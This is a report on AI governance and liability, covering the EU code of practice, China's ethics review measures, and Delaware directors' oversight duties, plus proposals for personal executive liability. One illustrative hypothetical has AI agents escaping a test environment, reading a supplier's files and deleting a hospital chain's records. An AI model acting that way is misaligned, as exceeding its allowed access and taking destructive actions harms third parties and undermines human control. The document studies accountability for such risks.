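The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, carries this risk. These companies must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

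The code's safety and security chapter contains ten commitments. The eighth is about who is responsible for systemic risk, and goes into much more detail than SB 53. It divides the work into four jobs and describes who might hold each:

- Oversight belongs to a committee of the board, such as a risk committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- Ownership of the risks belongs to executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research.
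- Support and monitoring belong to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development.
- Assurance belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who checks the others' work with outside help where appropriate.

A company that fills the jobs this way meets that part of the commitment, but it may also meet it in other ways. It must also give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. These resources might help OpenAI's part-time safety committee.

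Separating risk monitoring from research would be a real change at some companies. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, would not fit the code's description of a risk monitor because he also helps lead the company's research. Anthropic has signed the code and may have assigned risk monitoring to someone else.

Under the code, a signatory also promises to proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, using criteria it sets in advance. If it judges them unacceptable, it must take appropriate measures, which can include holding the model back or withdrawing it. Signatories must also send the European Commission's AI Office a report explaining their judgement, but the company makes the decision, and no official has to approve the report before the model goes on sale.

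OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and has to show in some other way that it does. It has joined the White House accord, which Microsoft and Amazon have not.

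The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for one violation in California. The company pays the fine, but other laws determine whether an executive can also be held personally responsible.

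These are the strongest powers over general-purpose models in the Western measures, but they are only four months old. They also cannot affect copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### China's ethics committees

China requires something much closer to an IRB. In 2023 its science ministry and nine other government bodies issued the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)*, which took effect on December 1. The measures followed a 2018 scandal in which the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Investigators found that he had forged his ethics approval.

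The measures cover research on people and animals, which IRBs and animal research committees review elsewhere. They also cover work that involves neither directly but could endanger health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. An organization that works in life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas. This applies to companies as well as universities, whoever funds the work. An organization without a suitable committee must entrust the review to an outside one.

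A committee must have at least seven members, with expertise in technology, ethics and law. The members must include both men and women and someone from outside the organization. The company chooses the members, as an American university does with its IRB, and must pay for the committee's work and protect its independence. The committee must register on a national platform and report to the authorities every year.

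Most projects need only the committee's approval. Projects on an official list also need an expert re-review. The list includes three kinds of AI work:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications that can mobilize public opinion or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

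A listed project goes through five steps.

1. The team submits its plan, including an assessment of the ethical risks and how it will control them.
2. The committee meets, with at least five members present, and forms an initial opinion. Decisions need the support of two-thirds of those attending, and normally take no more than 30 days.
3. If the committee's initial opinion is favourable, the company asks the local government or the ministry responsible for its industry to organize a re-review.
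4. That authority assembles at least five experts in the technology, ethics and law. Members of the company's own committee may not take part. The experts examine the project and the committee's opinion of it, and the authority normally replies within 30 days.
5. The committee makes the final decision on the basis of the experts' opinion.

The committee can approve the project, require changes or refuse it. It must base its decision on the experts' opinion, which gives the experts something close to a veto. After approval, the committee must normally check a listed project at least every six months, compared with every twelve for other projects, and it can suspend or stop the work.

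IRBs and company ethics boards both have reason to protect their organization's valuable projects. The re-review addresses this weakness because the second group of experts has less reason to do so. A Chinese company also cannot choose its re-reviewers, whereas an American company can look for a more agreeable board.

China's review also covers much more than an American IRB's, which leaves out the later political effects of something like the minimum-wage chatbot. In China, a chatbot built to change political opinions would probably be on the list, and its effect on the public would be a central question.

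That breadth also makes the system easier to abuse. Officials choose the experts, and a government can invoke "public order" against its critics. A project that helped people organize a protest might fail the review for reasons that have little to do with ethics. Although the re-reviewers are more independent of the company than an IRB is of its university, they are not independent of the state. Anyone copying the procedure elsewhere would need a different way to choose them.

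The measures apply to research and development, so they are not a general check on product releases. Separate rules, in force since August 2023, require companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The internet regulator runs that process, which focuses heavily on the content the service might generate. The ethics measures allow a listed project to skip the expert re-review if it already needs a government permit that takes ethics into account.

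The measures set no scale of fines, so punishment depends mostly on other laws. Authorities can penalize organizations and researchers who skip the review, forge an approval or start work without one. Committees do not have to publish their decisions, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often they refuse an AI project or whether company committees treat the process as a formality.

In August 2025 China's industry ministry published draft measures specifically for AI. The draft kept the committees and the expert re-review for the same three kinds of AI work. Reviewers would examine matters such as fairness, controllability, transparency and whether someone could trace responsibility for a system's decisions. The draft also proposed ethics service centres that could review projects for companies without a capable committee. This would help small companies, which may struggle to find seven qualified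 people. But a centre that relied on local companies for work might be tempted to please them, as a commercial IRB might.

### How the five measures compare

| Measure | Who is bound | Body or person required | Can it stop a release? | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal team, external auditor and independent board committee | The accord does not give the committee this power | No penalty |
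| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties on those with revenue above $500 million | None specified; large developers must describe their internal governance | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies, if their models have a connection with New York | None apparent in the final text; large developers must register with DIGIT | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
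| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act binds makers of models with systemic risk; the code binds those that sign | Under the code, people or bodies to oversee, own, monitor and check systemic risk | The company decides first; the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's ethics review measures | Organizations doing ethically sensitive research, including AI companies | Ethics committee of at least seven, plus outside experts for listed projects | The committee can refuse or halt research and development; a separate process governs public launch | Penalties under other laws |

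## When are directors and executives personally liable?

American AI safety laws fine companies rather than the people who run them. A court can make directors and executives pay personally under an older rule, Delaware's duty of oversight, but only if they acted in bad faith. The duty applies at Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which are Delaware corporations, but not at SpaceX, which reincorporated in Texas in 2024. Accounting, banking and food safety laws are stricter with individuals, and legislators could copy them for AI.

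### The duty of oversight

The duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that news of lawbreaking reaches them. Bafus, Bell and Grasso (2026), in *AI in the Boardroom*, set out the two routes to liability that Delaware's Supreme Court later drew from his ruling:

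1. The directors never set up any system of reports or controls.
2. They set one up but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring "red flags", which are clear warnings of wrongdoing.

For years, almost any reporting system was enough to defeat an oversight claim against directors. The Delaware Supreme Court required more in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after a listeria outbreak from Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people. Blue Bell's managers told the board about operations in general and decided for themselves whether to mention food safety. The court ruled that this was not enough for a "mission critical" risk, according to JD Supra. It let the shareholders' suit proceed.

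Boeing's board made a similar mistake with aircraft. Two of the company's 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), the judge found that no board committee was responsible for overseeing aircraft safety. The chief executive first wrote to the directors about a week after the first crash and treated the crash as a public relations problem. The directors first heard from the vice president responsible for safety in Boeing's airliner business after the second crash. Zurn let the shareholders pursue both routes, and the case settled for $237.5 million.

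Executives owe the duty too. In January 2023, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a claim that David Fairhurst, who ran human resources at McDonald's, had consciously ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment (Millard, Frank and colleagues, *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Derivative Claims*). Five weeks later, the same judge dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors (Goodwin, 2023). An executive's duty mainly covers their own area, so a head of safety at an AI company could be liable for hiding or ignoring warnings that never reached the board.

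### Why these claims usually fail

*Duty of Oversight* (2026) notes that Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Even gross carelessness is not enough. Since 1986, after an expensive judgment made insurers and directors nervous, Delaware has let companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness. The excuse does not cover bad faith, so shareholders have to show that directors knew they were not doing their job.

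Judges can infer this from a lack of safety oversight. In the 2021 case, Boeing had no safety committee, no rule that managers must report safety risks and no regular time for the board to discuss them. The directors' statements were even more damaging. One director, David Calhoun, said publicly that the board had met within 24 hours of the first crash to consider grounding the planes, a claim Zurn found he knew was false.

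A second Boeing case shows how much a reporting system protects directors. In January 2024, a panel blew off a Boeing jet at about 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. By then the board had a safety committee, which met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed safety at every meeting. The shareholders presented 95 pages of allegations about the reports the directors had received and argued that the reports were full of red flags. Zurn (2026) dismissed the case in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*.

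Zurn's ruling makes a red flag hard to prove. The warning must have reached the directors, pointed clearly to lawbreaking or a corporate disaster, and resembled what later went wrong, and the directors must have consciously ignored it. Boeing's directors had read in 2023 that workers were still wrongly certifying tasks as complete, and that efforts to stop this had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn did not count that as a red flag, because managers were working on the problem.

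This is a low standard for a company whose planes had already killed hundreds of people. But a stricter one could lead directors to ask for fewer reports if every frank report became evidence against those who read it.

Zurn also distinguished legal risk from business risk. Directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, but they have wide freedom to decide which lawful risks to take. According to a 2022 ruling she quoted, no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor a business risk. Much of the danger from AI still comes from lawful activity, which this distinction treats as business risk.

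Some claims survive a motion to dismiss. Delaware judges recently let shareholders pursue the directors and officers of eXp World Holdings over sexual misconduct, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026). They also let a similar oversight claim proceed at the drug maker Teligent. But surviving dismissal only allows a case to continue, and most then settle. Meta's directors and officers settled an $8 billion privacy claim for $190 million in 2025, on the second day of trial.

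The Blue Bell case went to trial in 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) calls it the first Caremark trial to finish. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Insurers have often paid for settlements of such claims, so a director with good insurance may never pay anything. Blue Bell's leaders lacked that protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026).

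### Two versions of an AI company

Suppose a Delaware company sells AI agents that do office work. In March, an agent escapes from a test environment and reads files on a supplier's server. Another does the same in June. Staff record both incidents in an internal log. In September, an agent the company has released deletes a hospital chain's records, and the company pays $600 million in compensation.

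In the first version, the board never sees the log. It has no safety committee, it has never told managers to report incidents, and the chief executive mentions safety only when he wants to. Shareholders who inspect the minutes find no discussion of safety. They would have a good claim by the first route because the company closely resembles Blue Bell. Bafus and colleagues expect that courts may extend the duty to cover AI at companies where it is central to the business, as it is here.

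The claim would probably fail if the directors had created a committee and ordered managers to report every escape, but the managers had hidden these two. The directors would have tried, which is what the duty requires. The executive who hid the reports would be at much greater risk of personal liability.

In the second version, the directors receive both reports. The second report warns that the same flaw allowed both escapes, that the flaw is in the product due for release in September, and that the company is breaking its own safety framework. The directors move on to the budget without acting on the warning. The claim against them by the second route is strong because the warning was specific, reached the board and described almost exactly what happened next.

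California's SB 53 could strengthen a claim against directors, because a large developer that breaks its own safety framework also breaks the law. Besides the risk of fines for the company, directors therefore have a personal reason to prefer a vague framework, which is harder to break.

Under the duty of oversight, directors are liable for refusing to look for problems, but seldom for making a reckless choice after looking. The directors would probably have escaped liability if they had asked for a repair that failed, or if the report had rated "agent reliability" as only a moderate concern. If no law forbade the release, they could also have discussed the flaw for three hours and knowingly accepted the risk without being liable.

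### Who can sue, and what public benefit status changes

The hospital's patients could not bring either claim. The duty protects the company and its shareholders, so the claim belongs to the company, which receives any damages. Shareholders can usually sue on its behalf only if they show that at least half of the directors could not fairly decide whether to sue. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's executives in 2021 because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to sue the executives itself.

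The company must also have lost something. If the agent had harmed thousands of people who never recovered any money, and the company's business had not suffered, the directors might owe nothing.

Public benefit status, which Anthropic and OpenAI have, would do little for those people, because only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the public purpose. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic, $2 million is roughly a millionth of the company's value, so many investors qualify. At OpenAI, which is still private, few besides the nonprofit and the largest investors hold 2%.

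A suit over how directors balanced profit against other interests would seldom cost them money. Under Delaware's statute, a director without a conflict of interest does not act in bad faith merely by striking the wrong balance, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. A judge could still order the company to change course. Public benefit status mainly protects directors who put safety ahead of profit and does little to punish those who don't, though they still have the ordinary duty of oversight.

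### Claims about AI so far

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026), and none appears to have done so since. In probably the closest case, from 2024, a judge dismissed a shareholder's complaint that a telecommunications company had not stopped its parent from pooling customer data to train AI (Law360, 2024). In November 2026, shareholders used Delaware law to challenge Meta's plan to raise capital for AI, according to a headline listed by the CLS Blue Sky Blog. That dispute seems to be about money rather than safety.

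Lying about AI is riskier for executives than overseeing it badly. In a 2026 fraud case, Delaware's top corporate judge signalled that a company or individual could be liable for attracting investment by presenting non-existent AI as a working product (Bloomberg Law, *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case*, 2026).

*Musk v. Altman* might have revealed more about the duties of people who run an AI company, but it was decided on a filing deadline. Elon Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI and its leaders of turning a charity he had funded into a business. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The time limit was three years (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day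 (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's donations or broken their promises to him, or whether Sam Altman had released a model without a safety review, as Musk's lawyer alleged. Musk's side plans to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had met the deadline was a question of fact, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Even a victory for Musk would have settled little about safety, since his claims were about a charity's money and purpose. The trial's main contribution to AI oversight was sworn testimony, including the safety committee chair's account of two delayed releases.

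### Three stronger models

Other laws make it easier to hold an individual responsible, partly because public authorities enforce them and do not have to show that shareholders lost money.

| Model | Who answers | What the authorities must prove | Possible punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US, 2002) | Chief executive and chief financial officer | They knew that the accounts they certified did not meet the law's requirements | Up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine if wilful |
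| Senior managers regime (UK, banks since 2016) | The executive named for each area | The bank broke a rule in that area, and the executive did not take reasonable steps to prevent it | An unlimited fine or a ban from the industry |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine (US, food and drugs) | Any executive with authority over the problem | The executive could have prevented or corrected a violation and did not | Up to a year in prison for a first offence |

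Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify in each quarterly and annual report that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood. They must also certify that they have evaluated the company's internal controls and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses. These certifications make it harder for them to claim that someone else was responsible for the accounts.

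Proving what executives knew is still difficult. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to be tried under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. The Act may have changed how companies manipulate their results more than how much they do it. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after it passed, American companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but relied more on business decisions, such as cutting research spending, to improve their results.

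The British regime deals with an earlier problem, that nobody may be clearly in charge. Each senior manager at a bank must have a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators must approve managers before they start. If something goes wrong, the regulator already knows whose job it was. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and later fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure a supplier was ready.

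Under the third and harshest model, an executive can be convicted without proof that he intended any harm. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors told him about rats in a Baltimore warehouse, and he relied on subordinates to deal with them. When the inspectors returned, they found more signs of rodents. Park was convicted, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). An executive can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

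Park's fine was only $250, but later punishments have been heavier. Two executives of an egg producer received three-month prison sentences after a salmonella outbreak in 2010. Blue Bell's former chief executive, Paul Kruse, pleaded guilty in 2023 to the same kind of offence over the listeria outbreak and agreed to pay $100,000. The shareholders' case over the same outbreak was then still three years from trial.

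### Did the British regime change conduct?

When the Bank of England's regulatory arm evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator. It also doesn't show whether customers suffered less harm. Every large British bank came under the regime at once, so there was no obvious comparison group.

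An earlier review by Britain's other financial regulator found that banks were taking the regime seriously, but that many could not explain what a breach of its conduct rules would look like in their own business. Regulators have fined few senior managers under the regime. Executives may have become more careful, or regulators may have found cases hard to prove. In 2025 the British government proposed halving the regime's administrative burden while keeping its core. The regime has probably made responsibilities clearer, but its effect on misconduct is unknown.

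### Should AI companies have something similar?

The best argument for copying these laws is that AI companies can now make dangerous decisions without outsiders knowing who made them. OpenAI did not name the person who judged Astra's safeguards sufficient. Executives also receive much of the gain from a successful launch, while strangers may bear much of the harm. A personal penalty would give executives a reason to ask awkward questions before the launch.

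Certification would be the easiest approach to copy. Before each major release, the chief executive could certify that the company had run the tests its framework required, given the board's safety committee the full results and reported every known escape. An auditor could check each of these claims. Certifying that a model is "safe" would be much less useful, because experts disagree about what "safe" means and an honest executive could easily be wrong.

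A British-style regime would go further by punishing executives who never tried to find out. But it needs a regulator that can approve senior staff, inspect companies and judge what steps were reasonable, and no American agency has that job for AI. The Park doctrine already covers AI products that the FDA regulates, such as some diagnostic software. Extending it to general-purpose models would be fair only for clear duties, like reporting an incident on time. Whether a safeguard is inadequate is much harder to agree on than whether a warehouse has rats, which was the problem in Park.

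One objection is that companies would find scapegoats. A safety officer might be legally responsible while the chief executive kept the power to launch. In the TSB case, regulators fined the chief information officer but not the chief executive. The law could reduce this risk by holding whoever has the final say responsible. At OpenAI, that would be the chief executive rather than the chair of the Safety Advisory Group, because the chief executive can overrule the group.

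Personal liability would also encourage defensive paperwork. Executives would collect memos proving that they had asked the right questions, and staff might avoid writing down doubts that could later be used to convict their boss. The second Boeing case shows that extensive reporting can protect directors from liability without preventing a plane's structural failure. Random checks by outside evaluators would help, because paperwork gives an executive less protection when someone else reruns the tests.

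The most serious objection to personal liability is that able people would refuse the jobs. Banks can recruit from a large pool of experienced managers, but few people understand advanced AI well enough to oversee it. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's safety committee while warning that the industry was not on track to control the risk. He might have declined if he could have gone to prison for a release that his colleagues approved over his objection. A sensible law would therefore apply to executives who run the dangerous activity and protect directors and safety staff who put their objections on record.
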